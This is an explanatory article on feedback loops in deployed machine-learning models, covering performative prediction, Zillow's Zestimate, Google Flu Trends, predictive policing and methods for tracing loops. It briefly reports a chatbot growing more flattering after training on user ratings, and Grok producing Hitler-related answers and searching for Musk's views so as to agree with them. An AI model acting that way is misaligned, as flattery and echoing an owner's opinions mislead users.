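# Feedback loops and unforeseen effects in deployed models that are updated with their own outputs

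## What a feedback loop in a deployed model is

A feedback loop in machine learning is a path by which a model's outputs change the data that the same model later receives or learns from. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A model is deployed when an organisation uses it on real cases. Most organisations later update the model, which can mean retraining it on newer records, training it further or, with a language model, giving it new instructions. Some of the newer records would be different if the deployed model had made different predictions.

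Feedback loops in deployed models all work in much the same way. The model produces an output, people react to it, a system logs what they do, and the next version is trained on that log. This happens with chatbots too. For example, ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering in April 2025 after an update that drew partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

Ordinary use of automatic house valuations can create a feedback loop. Zillow, an American property website, publishes a valuation called the Zestimate for more than 120 million homes. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network produces the estimates from tax records, the features of the home, earlier sales and, once a home is on the market, its list price. The company updates them several times a week. Sellers check the estimate before setting a price, and buyers check it before bidding. When the home sells, the price enters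 the public record, affects the estimates for similar homes and becomes part of the data for later versions of the model. Zillow's position is that the estimate should track the market and not drive it, but the company does not control how sellers use it.

### Direct and hidden loops

Later writers still cite the account of feedback loops in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They applied an old programming metaphor, technical debt, to machine learning. Technical debt is the extra work that building something quickly creates later. They wrote that live models that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, and that this creates "analysis debt", which means a team finds it hard to predict what a model will do before releasing it. Prediction is hard because part of the model's future behaviour depends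 on data that will not exist until after the release.

In a direct loop, the model itself selects or produces its future training data. For example, a bank that uses a model to approve loans records whether accepted applicants repay or default. Rejected applicants leave no repayment record, so the next version of the model learns only from applicants the previous version accepted. Direct loops take a lot of work to analyse, but Sculley and colleagues considered them the easier kind because they pose a statistical problem that researchers find natural to study.

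A hidden loop runs through other systems or the outside world, so no single team sees all of it. Sculley and colleagues imagined a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving the first system changes what users click, which alters the second system, which changes the clicks again. The systems can also belong to different companies. Two investment firms' stock-market models can influence each other through prices, and a bug in one model can change how the other buys and sells. The Zestimate loop is also hidden, because Zillow has the estimate and the sale price but no record of how the seller got from one to the other.

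Both sorts are harder to notice when they work gradually, as they may when a team updates its model infrequently. If a model updates every night and a metric jumps on Tuesday, an engineer can look at Monday's release. With yearly updates, the effect of the last version is mixed with the effects of other changes during the year, such as a new season, a new competitor or a change in interest rates. The team can attribute the effect to any of these, and the person who could have traced it to the model may have left.

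### The arithmetic of retraining

A very small model is enough to show what repeated updating can do. Suppose that a system predicts a single number, θ, which is its forecast of the average of some quantity. With no prediction around, the average would be μ. People act on the prediction, however, and their actions move the average to μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly outcomes follow the forecast. Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the average that the team has just observed:

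θ(next) = μ + εθ

Take μ = 10 and ε = 0.5. The team trains its first version on data from before the launch, so that version predicts 10.

| Version | Prediction | Average outcome after release | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The limit is θ = μ/(1 − ε), here 20, the value at which retraining leaves θ unchanged. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by ε.

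When ε is above 1, the same procedure makes the forecasts grow without limit. At ε = 1.2 they go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 and so on. A negative ε means that a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and the warning leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. At ε = −0.5 the forecasts swing from 10 to 5 to 7.5 to 6.25 and settle near 6.67. When ε is below −1, the swings grow. Retraining therefore settles when ε is between −1 and 1.

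The team would watch the error in the last column of the table, which halves with every release and then vanishes. This looks like success, since at 20 the model matches the average of its own data, but without the model that average would be 10. The team cannot detect this from accuracy on fresh data, because those data are also produced while the model is predicting 20. They have one equation, 20 = μ + 20ε, with two unknowns. It fits an underlying average of 20 with no influence from the model, but also an average of 10 with ε = 0.5, or 2 with ε = 0.9. To distinguish these cases, the team needs outcomes under a different prediction or no prediction, not more data of the same kind.

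One monitoring check that Sculley and colleagues recommend compares the distribution of predicted labels with that of observed labels. It is a good way to catch a sudden change in the world, but a model that stays at 20 would pass it. They acknowledge that the check is far from comprehensive, since a model that always predicts the average also passes.

### Stable points

Economists and sociologists worried about forecasts of this kind long before there was software to make them. Computer science got a general theory in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. In their notation θ stands for all the parameters of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or penalty, on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively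 stable if

θ* minimises, over all θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ*).

According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), if you deploy a stable model and fit a new model to the resulting data, you get the same model back. In the example above, 20 is the stable point.

The 2020 paper also gave a condition under which repeated retraining reaches such a point. In words, the data must respond to the model only weakly and smoothly, compared with how firmly the data pin the best model down. In symbols,

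ρ = Lβ/γ < 1.

Here L is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model. β limits how much a change in a data point can alter the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means a sharply defined best model. If the condition holds, each retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least the factor ρ, so all starting models converge to the same stable point. For the one-number forecast with squared error, β/γ is 1 and L is the size of ε, so the condition reduces to the rule found by hand.

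Farina and Perdomo, one of whom helped to write the original theory, now call its restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They usually fail because decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose that a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, and that this care lowers their true risk from 60% to 20%. If the model predicts 60%, the patients get extra care and the hospital records a rate of 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, the extra care stops, and the recorded rate returns to 60%. No prediction is stable in this case, so the model alternates between the two each time it is retrained.

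Farina and Perdomo get around this problem by randomising between models. In the hospital case, a model that predicts just over 50% could handle a quarter of the patients and one that predicts just under 50% the rest. The recorded average would then be 50%, and no other fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the pooled data. They prove that such stable mixtures always exist, however the model affects the data. They also prove that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, an algorithm can find one in a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This is useful for a small risk score but offers little for a neural network with billions of parameters, whose loss is not convex anyway. Stability means that the predictions agree with the data they bring about. It doesn't guarantee that anyone is better off, and the hospital's stable mixture leaves three quarters of its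 high-risk patients untreated.

### House prices, simulated and real

Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated this kind of loop with a house-price model whose users follow its estimates. He trained the first model on 30% of a well-known Boston house-price dataset, holding out a quarter of that portion for testing. Simulated users then arrived one at a time, each with a new house. With probability p, called usage, a user trusted the system and settled on a price drawn at random from around the estimate. A second parameter, adherence (s), set the spread of those prices, with smaller values keeping them closer to the estimate. The remaining users paid the price in the original data. Each new price replaced the oldest record in the current data, and the model retrained after every 20 users.

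Khritankov measured quality by R², the share of the variation in held-out prices that the model accounts for, where 1.0 is perfect. In his representative runs, R² rose towards 1.0 with each round, and it rose faster as p approached 1. A simple linear model started with a lower R² than a more flexible model built from decision trees, but overtook it within several rounds. When fewer than half the users followed the system, R² sometimes stopped rising before it reached 1.0, or fell. Widely scattered prices had a similar effect.

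The held-out test is standard good practice, but it gave no warning here because Khritankov drew the test houses from the same moving window as the training houses, so they carried the same copied prices. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) later used the model's errors to distinguish two outcomes. Errors that bunch ever more tightly around zero would not alarm anybody, but they mean the loop is reinforcing itself. If the errors spread out without limit, which would cause alarm, the system is amplifying its mistakes.

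Real sellers follow a model's price estimates less closely than simulated sellers do. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) estimated that raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raises its expected sale price by about $1,500, a reliance of 15%. This reliance makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. If a home is worth $400,000 and its Zestimate is $420,000, it would sell for about $403,000, and the measured error would be $17,000 instead of the true $20,000. At a reliance of 90%, the measured error would be only $2,000.

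Malik and Manzoor worry about this mechanism. In their theoretical model, mistakes about single homes fade because sellers have other sources of information, but errors in the algorithm's stated confidence do not correct in the same way. When sellers copy its estimates, the algorithm looks more accurate and the published range around each estimate narrows. Sellers then trust the estimates more and copy them more closely in the next round of prices. If nothing interrupts the process, sellers come to rely on the algorithm completely, and prices lose all connection with what buyers would otherwise have paid, even though the measured error is zero. Malik and Manzoor have one piece of suggestive evidence from outside the model. When Zillow overhauled its algorithm in June 2021, the displayed range widened although the estimates became more accurate, which would make sense if the old range had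 been too narrow. They say that this does not confirm their theory.

The best field evidence is more reassuring. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, followed homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh and used Zillow's surprise changes to its algorithm in 2019 as natural experiments. A Zestimate 1% higher before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. Once the list price was set, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by a further 0.081%. The loop is therefore real, and strong at the listing stage. But both effects are smaller than the 1% change that caused them, so a disturbance shrinks at every stage, much as it does when ε is below 1, and averaging over comparable homes shrinks it further. The disturbances to local markets from the declaration of the COVID-19 emergency in March 2020 also faded within a few months.

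Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop does not make errors persist, which seems right for the shocks they studied. This does not settle Malik and Manzoor's point about confidence, because accuracy figures can understate an error even when the error fades from the market. Zillow's current median error is 1.80% for homes on the market and 7.21% for homes that are not. Zillow attributes the difference to fresher information, including the list price, and that must explain much of it, but an earlier Zestimate helped to set the list price.

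### Loops and ordinary drift

Teams that run models use the word "drift" for a change over time in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy. Most drift is not caused by the model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital whose patients grow older as the population ages, which would happen without a model. But if the hospital's triage model alters when and how patients arrive, the model causes the drift.

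*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind intrinsic drift and the second performative drift. Ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart, and a system can easily have both at once. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) points out that most of the usual definitions of drift cover any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, without distinguishing which part of the process behind the data changed. The averages in the table above, 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, could just as well come from a model with no influence in a rising market.

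The distinction matters because it determines whether retraining will help. Retraining on recent data is the right response when the world has changed by itself, since it corrects the model. But if the model caused the change, retraining treats the model's own effect as an independent change in the world and starts the next round of the loop. A team that retrains automatically whenever a drift alarm sounds may be running the sequence from 10 to 20 without anyone having decided to.

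To tell the two apart, Gower-Winter and colleagues propose ignoring the model for some incoming cases and assigning their predictions by a fixed pattern, which is reversed at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever the pattern gives them a particular label, and the effect follows the label when the pattern is reversed, then the predictions are causing the change. In simulations, the method detected strong loops reliably, but weak ones only when each interval was long enough for an effect to build up. It falsely detected a loop in up to 20% of runs that had none. It also became less sensitive as the model handled more of the cases, so a more sensitive test means using the model for fewer of them.

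## Tracing where a model's outputs return to it

Before a team updates a deployed model, it should list every path by which the model's outputs could return to it as input. This is tedious, and much of it consists of asking colleagues what they do with a file. Without the list, the team won't know which effects to test for. Even a good test, such as the alternating pattern of predictions proposed by Gower-Winter and colleagues, can only detect an influence in the data the team has chosen to examine.

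### From output to input

The tracing has five steps.

1. **List the outputs.** A chatbot's main output is text, but many systems also produce scores, labels, rankings, summaries for staff and decisions about who handles a case. What the system leaves out matters too, such as the products that a recommender did not show.
2. **List who or what uses each output.** This includes customers and employees, but also other programs and other models.
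3. **Follow the records that each user leaves.** A customer who reads an answer may click, complain, buy something or go away. The first three usually leave a log entry, and the last often leaves nothing.
4. **Mark the records that reach the model again.** They can do so through training data, through retrieval (documents that the model looks up while answering), through memory (notes kept from earlier conversations) or through evaluation (the test cases and scores that decide whether a new version is good enough). Evaluation is easy to forget because it does not change the model directly. But if the old model helped to choose the test cases, they may approve a bad update.
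5. **Estimate the delay** between the output and its return.

The time an output takes to return to the model varies widely by route. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer on 10 January, the team closes its training set on 31 March, and the new version goes live on 1 May. The answer takes 111 days to return through retraining. If an employee also copies it into a help page, and the chatbot's search index refreshes overnight, it can return the next day. The search loop could repeat about a hundred times before the retraining loop finishes once, and a team that associates feedback with retraining would not be looking for it.

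It also helps to work backwards from each source of input, asking what produced its records and whether any model influenced them. This can reveal influences that people didn't mention when working forwards because they never thought of them as uses.

### Five kinds of loop to check for

Log entries record where data went, but not how a decision affected people. A checklist of feedback loops is useful for tracing those effects. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides automated decision-making into its parts and names five types of loop, one for each part that a decision can change. The researchers compared these types with 24 papers on feedback and fairness, and the types covered every case they found.

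| Loop | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Does the decision change who turns up next time? | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | Does it change the people themselves? | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | Does it change what the system records about them? | A lender approves a loan, the borrower repays it, and the borrower's credit score rises |
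| Outcome | Does it change the result that the model predicts? | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Does it change which cases enter the training or test data? | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |

The voice assistant shows why the sampling loop is hard to notice. Once the non-native speakers have left, the new recordings come from people the assistant already understands. The next version may work even worse for those who left, but they are no longer there to complain, and average accuracy among the remaining users may well go up.

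Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A recommender logs how long someone watches a video, and that time depends on which videos it offered, so the record changes even if the person's tastes do not. The difference affects the remedy, because better measurement can correct a misleading record but can't restore an opinion that the recommender has changed.

One decision can start several loops. Pagan and colleagues point out that all five can occur at once in lending, since a refusal may also discourage people from applying. They call a loop "adversarial" when people change their behaviour to get a better decision. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge, knowing that the hospital offers follow-up care to patients its model rates as high-risk.

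A team that finds a loop may not need to cut it, because some loops correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In one version, users left if they did not get a certain recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clicks on new recommendations corrected the estimate, and the error almost disappeared. The numbers are invented, but the contrast is a good reason to write down what each loop does before deciding what to do about it.

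### Undeclared consumers

The second step is to list who uses each output, but the model's owners often don't know. Sculley and colleagues used the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that takes a model's output as its input without the owners' knowledge. This usually happens innocently, as when a model writes its predictions to a shared file and an engineer on another team, working to a deadline, uses them because they are the most convenient signal available.

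Suppose an online shop has a model that predicts which orders customers will send back. The marketing team finds the scores in a shared table and offers free return postage to customers with low scores, expecting this to cost little. The free postage encourages returns. The model later trains on those returns and raises the scores, so marketing withdraws the offer and returns fall again. The model's owners think customers are behaving erratically, while marketing thinks the score has stopped working.

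Even correcting a model's scores can harm other systems that use them. If the scores have always been too high, a system that uses them will have adjusted to that. When the model's owners fix the scores, that system starts making errors its own owners can't explain. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving such systems a frozen copy of the old scores until their owners have tested the new ones, although the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

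It is best to prevent undeclared consumers. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, or strict service agreements that set out what each user of an output can expect. In practice, each consuming system gets its own credentials, and the team checks the access log for any system that is not on its list of declared consumers. Sculley and colleagues also recommend labelling data sources and model inputs so that software can check the whole chain of dependencies.

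Large companies need more than a log and a list. Meta (2025) describes its system for data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and where it went. Meta found that hand-drawn diagrams and spreadsheets could not keep up with billions of lines of changing code. Its tools analyze the code to work out where data could flow, and sample live requests to compare what came in with what went out. If a user enters "Buddhist" and the same word appears in a log record, the tools report a flow with high confidence. If a list of two religions becomes "count: 2", nothing matches, and a person has to review it. Meta first had to inventory its data and code, which took several years.

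Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) extends the method to the company's AI glasses. The system follows a user's interactions from the web servers through a logging program to the data warehouse, and from there to training jobs and the checkpoints (saved versions of a model) they produce. It also records which checkpoint handled a request and what the checkpoint returned. A training job can start only if Meta's rules allow every dataset in it to be used for the job's purpose, and automatic checks watch for new or altered flows. Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* describes a map of such data flows at Meta with billions of connections.

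Meta built this map for privacy, but it would also suit a search for feedback. An engineer could start from a model's logged responses and look for any route to a training job for that model. The search would still miss many routes. A chatbot's answer that an employee has reworded poses the same problem as "count: 2", and a customer who changes her mind after reading the answer leaves no text to match. Someone would still have to find those routes by asking people.

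### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how a loop can stay hidden inside one company. The service estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches. It was meant to anticipate figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically published about two weeks late.

In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the service had also overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures gave better results.

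Many people blamed the errors in Google Flu Trends on alarming news coverage, which could have led healthy people to search for symptoms. Lazer and colleagues thought this might have contributed but couldn't explain errors that lasted more than two years. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone searching for flu might see a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which may have led people to search for the difference between a cold and the flu. Searches for treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu both rose and fell closely with the errors in Flu Trends.

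Flu Trends assumed a fixed relation between these searches and illness, but the search engine's own suggestions were producing some of the searches. The engine based its suggestions largely on what other people had searched for, and when users clicked on them, the clicks became more searches. This loop was part of the search engine, and Flu Trends only took data from it. Tracing where the flu estimates went would therefore not have revealed the problem, but tracing the search counts back to what made people search might have.

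The evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so Lazer and colleagues used similar terms from another Google tool. The original model also had a weakness unrelated to feedback. Its developers had chosen from 50 million search terms to fit 1,152 data points, which made chance matches likely. They had already removed terms about high-school basketball, which is popular in the flu season. Still, the remedy Lazer and colleagues tested would have helped with either problem. Combining Flu Trends with older CDC data and regularly correcting it for its recent errors cut its average error by just over half. The CDC figures came from doctors, so a new feature in the search engine could not alter them in the same way.

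### Grok's searches about itself

A model that can search the web can receive its own outputs without being retrained. This happened in July 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers users on the social network X.

According to a statement by the Grok team in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a faulty update late on 7 July brought back old instructions that changed how the chatbot treated users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the episode became a meme. The team fixed the cause by removing the old code, but the posts about the episode remained.

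*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that after the new model, Grok 4, came out, users who asked it for its surname and nothing else consistently got the answer "Hitler". In a 15 July statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the meme. xAI also said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them.

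Grok produced an output, people copied it, a search engine found the copies, and within days Grok was using them as facts about itself. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have helped, because the material was on the web and not in the model's weights. Any version that had the same search tool and also searched for information about itself could have found it.

xAI's remedy was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. One new line told Grok not to base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it that on questions about its own identity, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching in those cases. This was quick, and it went to the right part of the loop. But the old posts stayed online, and the remedy works only as long as the model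 follows the instruction and recognises that a question is about itself. A question about xAI's history, say, could still bring up the same pages.

### A register of loops

The results of the tracing should fit on one page that people will read. Suppose a shop that sells coffee machines has a support assistant that answers customers by chat, built on a language model rented from another company. The assistant can look up help articles and search the web, and it saves a note after each conversation. It also tags each chat with a topic and predicts how difficult the chat will be, so that difficult ones can go to senior staff. Every three months the shop trains the assistant further on recent chats, then needs another month to test the new version.

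| Route | Delay | Owner | Sign that would show it | Can the shop cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste the assistant's answers into help articles, which it then looks up | 1–7 days | Help-page editor | Articles repeat the wording of earlier chats | Yes, if the editor checks each article against the manual |
| The assistant saves notes on a customer and reads them when the customer returns | Days to months | Assistant team | The same mistake about a customer recurs in several chats | Partly: notes can expire after 60 days |
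| Chats that end without a complaint become training data | 1–4 months | Training team | Stock phrases become more common with each version | Yes, by using only answers that staff wrote, but there are fewer |
| Chats that the assistant passes to staff become test questions | 1 month | Testing team | Test scores hold steady while complaints rise | Yes, by drawing test questions from all chats |
| "Difficult" chats wait for senior staff, the wait annoys customers, and the shop records the chats as difficult | 1–4 months | Support manager | Among similar questions, those with longer waits get worse ratings | Partly: more senior staff would shorten the wait |
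| Customers who get bad answers telephone instead | Weeks | Nobody yet | A topic disappears from chat while calls about it rise | No, but call transcripts can join the training data |
| The manuals team uses topic tags to choose which pages to rewrite, and the new pages change what customers ask | 2–6 months | Manuals team | Tag counts jump on the day of an update | Yes, if staff tag a sample of chats for the manuals team |
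| Customers post answers on forums, and the assistant finds them by web search | Days to years | Nobody yet | A page that the assistant cites repeats an old chat | Partly: the shop can block known forums but not every copy |

The help articles deserve attention first because that loop is the fastest and makes mistakes look reliable. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that the grinder has a two-year warranty when it has only one year, and an employee might paste that answer into an article. The next day, the assistant might give another customer the same answer with a link to the shop's own help page, and anyone who checked the source would find that it agreed. Marking machine-written text would warn the editor, but somebody would still have to check the answer against the manual.

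Some rows would be missing without the methods above. The manuals team is an undeclared consumer found through the access log. The row about waiting times came from asking whether a decision changes the outcome that the model predicts. A search for faulty records would miss that loop, because every record in it is an accurate account of customers who waited and were annoyed.

Two rows have no owner. This is common for loops that run through customers' behaviour, since no team is responsible for people who have stopped using its product. The shop should name an owner for these rows before the update, even if that person only compares chat topics with telephone topics once a month.

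### What the register misses

The register records routes that might contribute an ε to the arithmetic in the previous section, but not how strong they are. Weak routes can also combine. If bad answers drive away customers with unusual machines, there are fewer chats about those machines to train on, and staff write fewer articles about them. The register also goes out of date as soon as another team starts using the topic tags, so the shop needs to repeat the tracing before each update and check the access log in between.

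Its largest gap is what happens inside other companies. The firm that rents out the language model may train its next version on web pages that include the shop's help articles and its customers' forum posts. A rival's chatbot may pick up the mistake about the warranty and repeat it to people who then contact the shop. A search engine may start answering simple questions about coffee machines on its own results page, so only the harder ones reach the assistant. To the shop, all three look like a change in what customers ask.

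The shop can narrow this gap a little. It can use its contract to require the model's supplier to announce each new version and state whether it trains on the shop's chats. It can list the dates of outside changes it hears about next to the dates of its own updates, and occasionally search the web for distinctive sentences from the assistant's answers. None of these steps would uncover a loop between two companies that don't know about each other. Even Google, which ran both the search engine and the flu model and announced the relevant changes itself, published flu estimates that were too high for most of two years.

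## When the model decides which data is collected

A model that determines which cases get attention also determines which cases produce data. A bank, for example, has no repayment records for applicants it rejected. Police record more offences on the streets they patrol, and a website gets no clicks on products it never showed. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and researchers call the labels in such data selective because an earlier decision determined which cases have one.

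When a model decides which data is collected, some of its mistakes prevent the collection of the data that would correct them. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 10%. Its model predicts a 5% risk for taxi drivers, whose true rate is 15%. The bank lends to them, and the next version of the model learns from their defaults. The model also predicts a 20% risk for market traders, whose true rate is 8%. The bank refuses all of them, so it collects no data that could correct the estimate. After several updates, most of the overly optimistic estimates have been corrected, but the overly pessimistic ones remain. The bank's accuracy figures look good throughout because they cover only the loans it made.

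When a lender refuses an application, the missing repayment record shows up as an empty field. Missing data from an unpatrolled street is harder to notice, because the recorded crime count is close to zero whether the street is safe or crimes went unseen. A hospital record can be complete and accurate and still skew the next version of a model if the patient died because doctors acted on a wrong prediction.

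### An urn model of police patrols

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represented this process with an urn model from probability theory. Their model city has two areas, A and B, and one patrol a day. The urn holds a red ball for each crime record from A and a black ball for each from B. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

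Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, and a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either area. A gets 60% of the patrols on average, and therefore 60% of the new records. If the urn holds N balls and a fraction p of them are red, the expected fraction after one more record is

(pN + p)/(N + 1) = p.

The expected split therefore stays at 60/40 however much data arrives, although the true crime rates are equal.

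The split in any single city will drift away from 60%. Chance shifts it early on, but each later discovery moves it less, and it settles at a value drawn from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With six and four balls, the final split typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points, and B ends up with most of the patrols in a quarter of such cities. With 60 and 40, the typical difference is only 5 points. A longer history therefore makes the final split more predictable but no more accurate.

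With unequal rates, the split keeps shifting toward the area with the higher rate. If a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of its days in A and 11% of its days in B, practically all patrols go to B in the long run, whereas allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% there.

Reaching the long-run result can take a very large number of records, though. In this urn, the number of records from B grows roughly in proportion to the number from A raised to the power 1.1. A city that starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B would typically need almost 7,000 records before patrols were split evenly, and more than a hundred trillion before B had 90% of them. If crime were twice as common in B as in A, B would reach 90% after about 8,000 records.

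Patrols can become concentrated much faster if the police always go to whichever area has more records, rather than dividing patrols in proportion to the records. Under this rule, A would get every patrol from the first day, and B, where crime is slightly more common, would never get another record. Commercial software is closer to this rule than to the urn, since it usually picks a fixed number of places with the highest forecasts.

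Residents also report crimes that no patrol has seen. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway loop but cannot remove it on their own. Their solution is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. The police keep a record from one area with a probability equal to the other area's share of the patrols, so the more they patrol an area, the less likely they are to keep each record from it. Over 1,000 patrols with the split at 60/40, the expected numbers are:

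| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Chance of a discovery per patrol | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes discovered | 60 | 44 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 40% | 60% |
| Records kept | 24 | 26.4 |

The records kept are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the true rates. This holds for any split, because the expected number of records kept from A is proportional to (A's share) × (A's crime rate) × (B's share), and the number from B is proportional to (B's share) × (B's crime rate) × (A's share). Both products contain both shares, so the shares cancel. Over time the split moves to the true proportions. A police department can use the method with software whose code it cannot see, because the method changes only the input.

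The correction discards about half of the records when patrols are split 60/40, and about nine in ten when they are split 95/5, so it leaves the least data when the loop has skewed patrols the most. Giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas would waste less data. Both methods assume that discoveries rise in proportion to patrols, and neither can correct for an area that gets no patrols.

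### Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They chose drug offences because a national health survey includes drug use unknown to the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the census, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

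Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors of such software, on the Oakland records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police mostly to the places where the records already overstated drug crime, and they described it as "predicting future policing, not future crime". Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

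So far this shows only that the algorithm passes on a bias in its data. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed these extra crimes into the next day's forecast. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% is an assumption about what officers would find, and police in Oakland did not follow these forecasts.

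Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports and does not forecast drug crime. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), an American non-profit organisation, that the Oakland data included reports that did not lead to an arrest, and that residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. Critics also objected that drug users do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. She also argued that extra discoveries in targeted places would distort later forecasts even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, which is the stronger answer where feedback is concerned.

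*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrest data from a randomised field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet on a side, chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The choice between them was random, and the officers did not know which had been used. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves.

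Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests whether or not the algorithm chose the boxes. When it did, total arrests in a division stayed the same or fell slightly, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the higher number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. As a percentage of crimes in the boxes, arrests fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two.

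Brantingham and Mohler disclosed a conflict of interest, as they were co-founders and directors of PredPol. The random assignment still makes the main comparison hard to dismiss. But the comparison is with human analysts, so it cannot show whether arrests were already unfair under both methods, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

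The two studies do not contradict each other outright, because they asked different questions:

| | Oakland | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Simulation on past records | Randomised field trial |
| Crimes | Drug offences, which police mostly discover | Burglary and car crime, which victims mostly report |
| Compared with | Estimated drug use | Boxes chosen by police analysts |
| Outcome | Where police would go, and how forecasts change | Who was arrested, and how often |

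The trial was also a weak test for a feedback loop. The analyst and the algorithm worked in the same division, so if patrols distorted the records, both methods' later maps would have suffered. To see a loop build up, the police would have had to give each method its own districts and records for a long time. Arrests doubled inside the boxes, which is the effect that Lum and Isaac's simulation assumed. This did little harm in Los Angeles because the algorithm did not learn from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that "pessimism may be warranted" if such a system used data on arrests or on crimes that police pursue at their own discretion.

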